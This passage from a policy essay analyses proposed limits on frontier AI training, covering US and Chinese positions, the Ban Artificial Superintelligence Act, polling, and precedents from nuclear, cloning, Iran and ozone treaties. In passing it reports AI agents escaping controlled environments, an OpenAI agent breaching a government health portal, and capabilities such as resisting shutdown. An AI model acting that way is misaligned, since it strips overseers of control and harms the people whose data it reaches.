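This conduct has several possible explanations. The administration may see little danger in superintelligence. It may fear superintelligence but expect China to build it if the United States stops. Or it may be ready to accept a limit and be hiding this to get better terms, as the bargaining model predicts a frightened party might. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" doesn't settle the question, because he could have said it out of conviction or to make his willingness to race more believable. A Chinese offer to halt under inspection would be a better test, because distrust alone could not easily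 explain a U.S. refusal.

### What China's conduct implies

Chinese leaders talk more about control. Xi said in Washington that both countries must ensure that AI "is always under human control". His foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on 23 October for "globally applicable rules and standards", as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). These phrases would suit a far-danger party, but neither man named a capability that developers should not reach, and a government can support human control without giving up any training runs.

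How China spends its resources may be more informative. The Los Angeles Times describes a state-sanctioned strategy of building AI into particular industries, with models trained for individual tasks, while American companies race to build AGI. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says China sees several races instead of one and concentrates on using AI in manufacturing, robotics and connected devices. If this is China's real aim, a halt should hurt China less than the United States. China could spend years adopting existing models and narrow systems in its factories, which would provide most of what it wants.

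This emphasis has two possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders really are less convinced that AGI is near or decisive, so they see loss of control as a rather abstract danger. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI. He says that its laboratories are short of computing power, that many of its technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that China did not fall behind on purpose. The American scholar Matt Sheehan describes a suspicion in Washington that the talk of applications might be "a fake out" for a hidden AGI programme. He also points to a huge gap in money, with OpenAI then valued at around $800 billion and leading Chinese companies at around $20 billion.

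A country with too few chips would concentrate on applications whether or not it wanted AGI, so China's present conduct cannot show which explanation is right. If China's chip supply increased greatly and its companies still put the additional chips into factories and robots, that would support Sullivan's account, whereas a move to much larger training runs would support Remler's.

China's warnings about danger have the same problem. In 2024 its delegates treated runaway AI as theoretical, but in 2026 Xi himself raised the issue of human control. He may have changed his mind after Mythos and after American agents escaped. But a country that is behind also has more reason to call for restraint as its rival pulls further ahead. American officials remember earlier negotiations, such as those on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing claimed to be behind and won concessions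 that Washington later regretted.

#### The fear of a permanent lower level

A halt would preserve the American lead, while a cap at the level of the best American model would let Chinese companies catch up, though more slowly if the chip controls continued. China should therefore prefer the cap if it cares most about equality, and the halt if it cares most about safety. Wang has defined fairness between the two countries as "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was speaking about relations in general, but a halt would fit this principle poorly if it preserved an American lead.

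The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has a more basic objection to a fixed limit. He argues that no single line can permanently divide safe AI from unsafe AI. The evidence on algorithms supports him, since their improvement allows stronger models under the same FLOP ceiling every year. A line can also become too strict if researchers learn to control systems that once seemed dangerous.

This is a strong argument against a permanent numerical limit, but not against one that can be revised. Speed limits and drug doses are useful even though they change. China's fear of being held down matters here because the parties would have to revise the limit regularly. If raising it required American consent, Washington could refuse whenever China was about to benefit. If it did not, Washington would fear that China could loosen the limit by itself. Liu's argument could lead a government to ask for fair rules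 of revision, or it could serve as an excuse for never accepting a limit.

Access to chips might make a halt easier for China to accept, since its delegates brought up export controls unprompted in Geneva. Inference-only chips would be safer to sell and would suit China's plan to use AI across its economy. But the offer may appeal to China less than it would have in 2024. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply.

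### Demands in Congress

The clearest official demands for a limit have come from American legislators in the minority. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). A ban on construction is easy to check, but it would hold back chatbots as well as training, because both need data centres. It would also let a company train a stronger model in the data centres it already has.

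The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules and can review models.

Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence changed during September. The summary they published when they announced the bill covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The statement released with the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The later wording is less likely to cover a model such as Astra, which could equal people at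 many tasks without surpassing them at most. Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, and a model might meet only one of those standards.

Under the definition, an AI also counts as superintelligence if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This is close to a legal definition of the danger level. Its advantage is that it does not depend on how many tasks a model can do, but like other capability tests, it would be applied after somebody had built the model.

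The sponsors do not mention an exemption for medical models or other narrow systems in either of their summaries. Such systems should fall outside the first part of the definition, since they do not outperform people in most domains. Whether the pause would cover them depends on what counts as "advanced" AI.

Existing general models would probably stay on sale, though perhaps with changes. The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Casar says the bill would also immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Read broadly, this would forbid Anthropic from using its current models for much of its research. A limit on training now seems to need a rule of this kind on inference.

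People who violated or evaded the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but the American ban would not depend on other countries acting.

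| Measure | What it stops | What happens to existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders' bill of March | Construction of new data centres | They stay, but companies cannot build more sites to run them |
| Executive order of June | Nothing | They stay |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence for good, advanced development for a time | They stay unless the definition covers them; regulators may have some abilities removed |
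| White House accord | Nothing | They stay |

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the September bill is unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans. Trump could also veto it, and an override would take two-thirds of both chambers. Sanders and Casar want Democrats to make the bill a priority if they win control of Congress. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Milder oversight has wider support. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

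Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, repeated the demand in November. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang of Meta, who wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. She wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and that it could not wait until 2027. Like Sanders and Casar, she wants both a pause and a ban. Legislators who disagree about where danger begins can support the combination, because the ban suits a far-danger party and the pause would satisfy a near-danger party.

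### Public opinion

Polls suggest that the same combination would be popular in the United States, although the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

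The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing. Both groups would support a limit today, but they would disagree on when to end it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so the answer options it offered deserve some scrutiny, though the gap between 64% and 5% is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

The question was about *superhuman* AI, so the answers are little evidence of how many respondents would give up ChatGPT or forgo its next version. People who use a chatbot every day could easily oppose superintelligence. Researchers would learn more by asking the same people separately about existing chatbots, somewhat stronger ones, medical models and superintelligence, without calling them all "AI". They should also ask whether respondents would still want a limit if China did not accept one, because respondents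 would hear that objection most often in a real debate.

### States without frontier laboratories

Most countries have no company that could train a frontier system, but they are still exposed to accidents involving these systems. In 2026, Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, although Australia had no part in deciding to train or test that agent.

These countries have more to gain from a limit than the two leaders, even if they share the leaders' beliefs about the danger. In the worked example, the far-danger party rejected every limit once it put the risk of a race at 5%. A country that held those beliefs and faced the full risk, but received only half the benefits of each option, would value the race at zero and both the halt and the higher cap at 15, so it would want a limit. A cap would suit it especially well if it hoped to catch up with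 models of its own.

Such a country would still want guaranteed access. Under a halt, the few companies that owned approved models could raise prices or withdraw the service. The American chip rules of November reach data centres in other countries, so the fear of losing access is reasonable. A country could ask for a fixed price, an assured supply of computing power to run the models, and a share of any medicines developed under an exemption. Asking for the service would be wiser than asking for the weights, because anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

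China has offered these countries a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Xi promoted it in November 2025 as a body that could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. The proposals could give smaller countries a voice, but they cover access and common rules and do not include a cap on frontier AI. They may also be a way for China to gather allies against a United States that rejects international regulation, though the offer alone does not reveal the motive.

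Smaller countries could achieve little through an organisation that the United States did not join. The Korean economist Heo Yoon said of trade that few countries believe in a new order that excludes the Americans. The same is probably true of AI as long as American companies own the best models.

Of these countries, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan have more leverage than their lack of laboratories suggests, because they control the main bottlenecks in making AI chips. Together, they could sell only to countries that accepted inspections, or insist that new factories produce inference-only chips. A country that acted alone would risk losing customers and American protection, which would be especially dangerous for Taiwan and South Korea. They would therefore need to commit at the same time, but each might wait for the others because of the same lack of trust that divides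 Washington and Beijing.

Smaller countries would also want a vote in any agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would at first be bound by a limit that only the United States and China could change. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft has a larger council, whose ten elected members could in principle outvote the United States and China together. That makes it more attractive to smaller countries and much less attractive to those two.

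## Partial bans in earlier treaties and how a limit ends

Governments have had to choose between total and partial bans before. In negotiations over nuclear tests, human cloning, uranium enrichment and ozone-depleting chemicals, some parties judged a lesser form of the activity acceptable, as a far-danger party does with AI.

### Nuclear tests: from 150 kilotons to zero

The first nuclear test ban was partial because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspection. President Kennedy sought a ban on all nuclear tests in 1962 and 1963, but the two countries disagreed about the number of on-site inspections (Arms Control Association, 2025). They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and continued testing underground.

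In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban talks (Johnson 2009), reports that the British negotiator John Edmonds thought this put no serious limit on new weapons. The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal thought it did harm, because it gave an impression of restraint while obstructing a total ban. An AI ceiling set above every model that companies planned to train would be open to the same objection.

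President Carter wanted a total ban on nuclear tests, and opened talks with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1977. American weapons laboratories objected that they needed occasional tests to check that old weapons still worked, and that the Soviet Union could hide small tests. To appease them, Carter shortened the proposed ban to five years and then three, and agreed to allow explosions of up to 100 pounds. These concessions pleased nobody. The British were disappointed, campaigners refused to endorse continued testing, and journalists speculated that Carter had chosen three years to leave the next president free to test. The talks ended without a treaty.

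When negotiations resumed in 1994, the five recognised nuclear powers privately discussed how large an explosion the treaty should still allow. Johnson gives their preferences in the equivalent weight of TNT.

| Country | Largest explosion it wanted to allow |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg |
| Britain | About 45 kg |
| Russia | 10 tonnes |
| France | 100–300 tonnes |
| China | Perhaps 500 tonnes, if there had to be a threshold |

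The largest figure is almost 280,000 times the smallest. China officially wanted no threshold for weapons tests but wanted an exemption for "peaceful" explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for large excavations.

The countries without nuclear weapons had some leverage, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids them to acquire any, was due for renewal in 1995. The nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent. France hinted that it might abandon the test ban if they failed, while many other countries wanted the test ban first. In May 1995 the members made the NPT permanent in return for promises that included a test ban by 1996, so the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their leverage before they had the test ban treaty. China tested a bomb four days later, and within five weeks France had announced a new series of tests.

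Two technical findings helped defeat the exception for small tests. Physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, showed that explosions of 100 to 200 tonnes were large enough to help develop new thermonuclear weapons. Then the JASON group, which advises the US government on science, concluded that tests below one kiloton would do little to keep existing weapons safe, which was their declared purpose. Negotiators could likewise ask whether an exemption from an AI limit would serve its declared purpose and how much it would help develop the systems the limit forbids. A protein model would probably qualify for an exemption, but a general model that a company wanted to train "for safety research" might not.

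The French tests also provoked demonstrations and boycotts of French wine around the world. In August 1995 France and the United States accepted a ban on explosions of any size, and the other nuclear powers eventually followed. President Clinton won over opponents at home with six conditions, including generous funding for the weapons laboratories, a continued ability to resume testing, and readiness to leave the treaty if experts could no longer vouch for an important weapon. China accepted a ban on peaceful explosions in return for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider them. Every member at the conference would have to agree to permit one, and every member would then have to accept an amendment. This will probably never happen, but the clause let China sign without giving up the option permanently.

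A limit of zero was a natural focal point, but it still needed a definition. According to the US State Department, as cited by the Arms Control Association, the treaty forbids any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction (one that grows exponentially). Laboratories may still simulate explosions on computers and do experiments that stop short of such a reaction. Indonesia had wanted to ban the simulations too.

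A worldwide network of sensors checks for explosions banned by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The network was only 60% complete when North Korea tested a small bomb in 2006, but 20 stations detected it. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Advancing the CTBT and Defending the De Facto Nuclear Test Moratorium* (2023) warns that very small explosions are still hard to detect without on-site inspectors. The treaty provides for such inspections, but only once it is in force. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are still missing. ADST (2016), which records American diplomats' recollections, notes that the US Senate rejected the treaty, though Clinton continued the moratorium on tests.

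Opponents of the treaty argue that a zero limit harms countries that obey it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes a former head of Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, who warned of an "intolerable disadvantage" if others tested up to the limit of detection. The dispute revived in October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, according to the European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025). SpaceWar reports that an American official later accused China of planning tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and Russia of secret smaller ones. The American government was defending its own plans when it made these accusations. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) adds that American officials had already debated new tests in 2020 as a way to gain leverage over Russia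 and China.

The test ban resembles a halt on AI more than it resembles a shutdown, because the nuclear powers kept their weapons and gave up the explosions they used to develop new ones. Between 1996 and the end of 2025, none of the five announced another nuclear explosion, although the treaty was never in force. But a training run is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground in other countries. The nuclear powers could also use simulation and the results of about 2,000 past tests in place of new ones, whereas AI companies have no comparable substitute for training. And a country that cheats with a tiny explosion learns only a little, so the others can tolerate some doubt about whether it is complying. They could tolerate much less if a single hidden training run might produce superintelligence.

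### Human cloning: a total ban or none

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against cloning human babies. Hardly any government wanted to defend that practice, but scientists also hoped to clone embryos for medical research and destroy them after a few days. Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to let each country decide whether to allow research cloning. The United States, Costa Rica, the Vatican and many Catholic countries wanted to ban both.

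Supporters of a total ban on human cloning believed that creating embryos in order to destroy them was wrong in itself. They also thought a partial ban would be hard to enforce, because research and reproduction use the same technique until somebody places the embryo in a womb, and inspectors could hardly follow every cloned embryo once laboratories had a supply. This second argument is about breakout time, though nobody used that term. Britain responded by threatening to stay out of any treaty that banned research cloning.

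In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of a human cloning treaty. Neither side could win broad support for a treaty, so in March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asks governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". The declaration is not binding and has no inspectors, and countries that permitted research cloning said they would continue.

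Almost every country supported a ban on cloning babies in principle, but the United States and its allies preferred no treaty to one that banned only this and so seemed to approve of research cloning. If near-danger parties likewise refused any AI agreement that appeared to approve of chatbots, a far-danger party could fail to get a ban on superintelligence even though every party wanted one.

The failure did little visible harm. Many countries banned reproductive cloning on their own, nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, and researchers found another way to make similar stem cells from adult tissue. This is no reassurance about AI, because cloning a baby is dangerous for the child and the mother but brings no military advantage and little profit, so countries had no reason to race. A country's ban was also worth having even if its neighbour had none.

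### Iran: a limit measured in breakout time

The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Iran argued that this right includes enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations typically need a share of 3% to 5% and weapons about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both.

Permitted uranium enrichment brings a state much closer to forbidden weapons-grade material. Enriching natural uranium to reactor-fuel level takes roughly two-thirds of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths. A stock of reactor fuel therefore stores enrichment work already done, much as a trained AI model stores the work of training it.

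For years the United States and its allies demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran increased its centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000, which made its refusal worse for the other side. In 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit enrichment rather than stop it, in exchange for relief from sanctions.

The negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months. For ten years Iran would enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its oldest type of centrifuge. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The agreement also restricted research on better centrifuges, since these would have shortened the time needed to make a bomb's worth of material, just as better algorithms shorten a training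 run. International inspectors monitored the declared sites continuously and could seek access to others, though a dispute over access might last 24 days. If Iran broke the terms, the old UN sanctions could return.

Critics focused on the dates when the limits would end. President Obama acknowledged that after about 13 years the breakout time might shrink almost to zero. His supporters answered that a long delay was worth having and that inspections would continue. President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. American officials later estimated the breakout time at a week or two. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites.

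The agreement is good evidence that negotiators can turn a breakout time into numbers that inspectors can check. It is also evidence that such a limit can fail because the other side stops providing the benefits it promised in return. An AI agreement that rewarded countries with access to chips or services would face the same risk after every change of government.

The comparison between the limits on Iran's uranium enrichment and a limit on AI fails in several ways. Physics fixes the work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium, while the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The enrichment limits applied only to Iran, whereas the United States and China would both have to accept an AI limit. Even with a first bomb, Iran would have been much weaker than the countries that opposed it, so they could have responded after it was built. A country that broke an AI limit and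 built superintelligence might leave nobody able to respond.

### Ozone: essential uses and payments

The treaties on the ozone layer have the best record of the four. As Finke explains, the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members mainly to research. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals such as the CFCs that factories used in refrigerators and spray cans.

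When the members moved from reducing these chemicals to banning them, they kept an exemption for essential uses. A use qualifies if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if no feasible substitute exists. A government applies for a stated quantity, a technical panel examines the request, and the members decide. For example, manufacturers could keep making CFC inhalers for patients with asthma until substitutes became available. The last of these exemptions ended in the 2010s.

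A similar exemption could protect medical AI during a halt. A developer would apply to train a specific model for a specific purpose, and permission would expire unless member countries renewed it. But exemptions attract lobbying. When richer countries had to give up the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, the United States got an exemption for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991, largely for its farmers.

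Poorer countries wanted a different exception. India and China stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should not now deny refrigerators to everyone else. The protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply, but India and China joined only after the members created a fund in 1990 to pay for poorer countries' conversion to other chemicals. Restrictions on trade with non-members gave other countries a reason to join.

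Members of the Montreal Protocol report what they produce and trade, and scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. A limit on AI training could not be checked this way, because training runs can't be measured by sampling the atmosphere.

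Manufacturers also had or soon found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, and some stood to profit from selling the substitutes. Narrow AI systems may replace some uses of stronger general models, but probably not most. CFCs offered no military advantage, and exempting uses such as inhalers did not help anyone build a forbidden weapon. The protocol is a useful model for exemptions and payments, but its negotiators did not have to overcome the fear of falling behind a rival.

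### What would allow the limit to rise?

The ozone treaties became stricter over time, whereas most supporters of an AI limit expect the ceiling to rise as AI becomes safer. Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties and found no treaty with specific criteria for ending it as a whole. These treaties mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke therefore proposes writing *relaxation conditions* into the agreement. Each time the parties met one, the ceiling on training compute would rise, and a large enough increase would in effect end the limit. He judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed here in roughly the order he ranks them. *Accuracy* means that the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer. *Preservation of sovereignty* means that governments keep enough control to be willing to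 join and stay. *Verifiability* means that everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition. *Precedent* means that something similar has worked before. In ranking the criteria, he assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

His grades for seven types of condition are as follows.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
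|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit has no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

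*Preparedness* covers technical safety and society's ability to cope, for example with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the only type that Finke grades high on accuracy, but someone has to decide when there has been enough progress. A council of experts could estimate the chance that unrestricted development would cause a catastrophe. But governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts and resent being bound by their estimate. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs.

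Practical tests are easier to run but can mislead. Finke describes one in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, and none got answers to all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that relied on the first test would have raised its ceiling too soon.

Finke also suggests requiring a demonstration that a system above a stated capability withstands such attacks. If that capability is above the ceiling, someone must break the limit to show that it can safely be raised. If it is below the ceiling, the test gives only indirect evidence about stronger systems. Limited exemptions for supervised safety experiments might solve this problem, but a party that thinks danger is near would see those experiments as the training runs it wanted to prevent.

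A similar problem arose in the nuclear test talks when Iran and Russia suggested allowing peaceful explosions once someone could show that they had no military benefit. Campaigners pointed out that this would give weapons laboratories a reason to keep design teams working to meet the condition. A condition for relaxing limits on AI could likewise give companies a legal reason to keep doing frontier research.

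An absence of incidents is a weaker condition for easing the limit than its medium grade for accuracy suggests. Finke himself doubts that a safe record with permitted systems would reveal much about stronger ones, and notes that someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident. A single global project would give governments more control over the pace, but they would still have to decide when it could go further. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could block any increase by staying out.

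### Five years, or as long as it takes

Since nobody can yet write good conditions for ending the limit, Finke recommends giving an organisation five years to propose some while the limit is in force. Its proposals would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. They would then need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. During this time a country could leave because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on how fast an outsider could build a data centre, and he would include no right of withdrawal if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

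The right to leave is easy to abuse, because the country that leaves usually decides which events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. North Korea left the NPT in 2003, citing American hostility, and the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. Other governments still dispute North Korea's withdrawal. But a government may never sign a treaty it can't leave, especially if it expects its view of AI to change.

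A fixed ceiling would also become much looser over five years, even if no one agreed to change it. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, not far below the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest lifting it once research on *alignment* (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) has had years of success and there is a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence. Their other suggested conditions are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues accept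 that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but doubt it would be enough. They prefer to prepare for a long halt that leaders could later shorten.

These conditions are stricter than Finke's and no easier to verify. Researchers could have a long record of success on weak models and still not know whether their methods work on superintelligence. "Consensus" also needs a definition, since a few dissenting experts could otherwise prolong the halt indefinitely. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may have to weigh the danger of ending the agreement against the danger that someone is secretly building superintelligence despite it.

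The related draft published with *If Anyone Builds It* has no end date either, but its members would review the treaty every three years. Changing the main articles would require every member's consent, but a simple majority of the council could change the training thresholds. A country that thinks the danger is far off might therefore be able to get the ceiling raised, though the draft does not guarantee this.

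The two plans differ mainly in what happens if the parties cannot agree. Under Finke's plan the limit eventually ends, which favours a party that can tolerate a race, because it only has to refuse every proposal and wait. The other plan keeps the limit in place, so it favours a party that thinks danger is near.

### Why exit terms matter most to a far-danger party

A party that thinks danger is near can accept a halt with no planned end, because it does not want the next models. A sceptic dislikes the limit from the first day. A party that thinks danger is further off gives up models it considers safe and useful, so its loss depends heavily on how long the limit lasts and whether the limit can be raised.

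To see the effect, suppose the values in the earlier worked example build up evenly over ten years, and that B, the far-danger party, puts the risk of a race at 6.8%. A race is then worth 32 to B and a halt only 30, so B refuses the halt. Now suppose the parties will raise the limit to the higher cap after five years if AI passes certain tests, and both think it has an 80% chance of passing. If the tests are accurate and AI passes, A, the near-danger party, lowers its estimate of the higher cap's risk from 10% to 2%.

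| Terms | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate race | −300 | 32 |
| Halt for all ten years | 10 | 30 |
| Halt that may become a higher cap, with accurate tests | 18 | 34 |
| Halt that may become a higher cap, with tests that tell A nothing | −14 | 34 |
| Halt for five years, then a race | −145 | 31 |
| The same, but preparation makes the race more dangerous | −195 | 15 |

B signs because the agreement includes a path to a higher cap. If the tests are accurate, A is better off too, because it gains safer access to stronger models. If the tests are uninformative, A still prefers the agreement to a race but would rather have a permanent halt. The two parties should therefore argue more about who writes the tests and who judges the results than about whether the limit can ever rise.

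A fixed end date is much less attractive to both. In the last row, companies and governments spend the halt collecting chips and designing the models they will train on the day it ends, which raises A's estimate of the risk from the later race to 50% and B's to 10%. Something similar happened under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships and let any member end it from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. By then its navy had begun to design the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, and a shipyard started building it in 1937.

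A date for *renewal* can still be useful. According to Johnson, some negotiators insisted on a 25-year term for the NPT because they were unsure how well the treaty would work. When the term ran out in 1995, countries without nuclear weapons could demand progress on the test ban. China might want a similar opportunity under an AI agreement, in case the United States kept finding reasons not to raise the ceiling.

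For a far-danger party, the best terms would probably keep the limit in force if talks stalled but raise it in small steps when AI passed tests the parties had agreed on in advance. Small steps would also help a near-danger party, since each would reveal something about the next, and a mistake would be less likely to carry AI far past the danger level. Both parties would need to be able to lower the limit if a permitted model turned out to be more capable than expected. That would be hard, because companies would by then be selling the model and customers would object to losing it.
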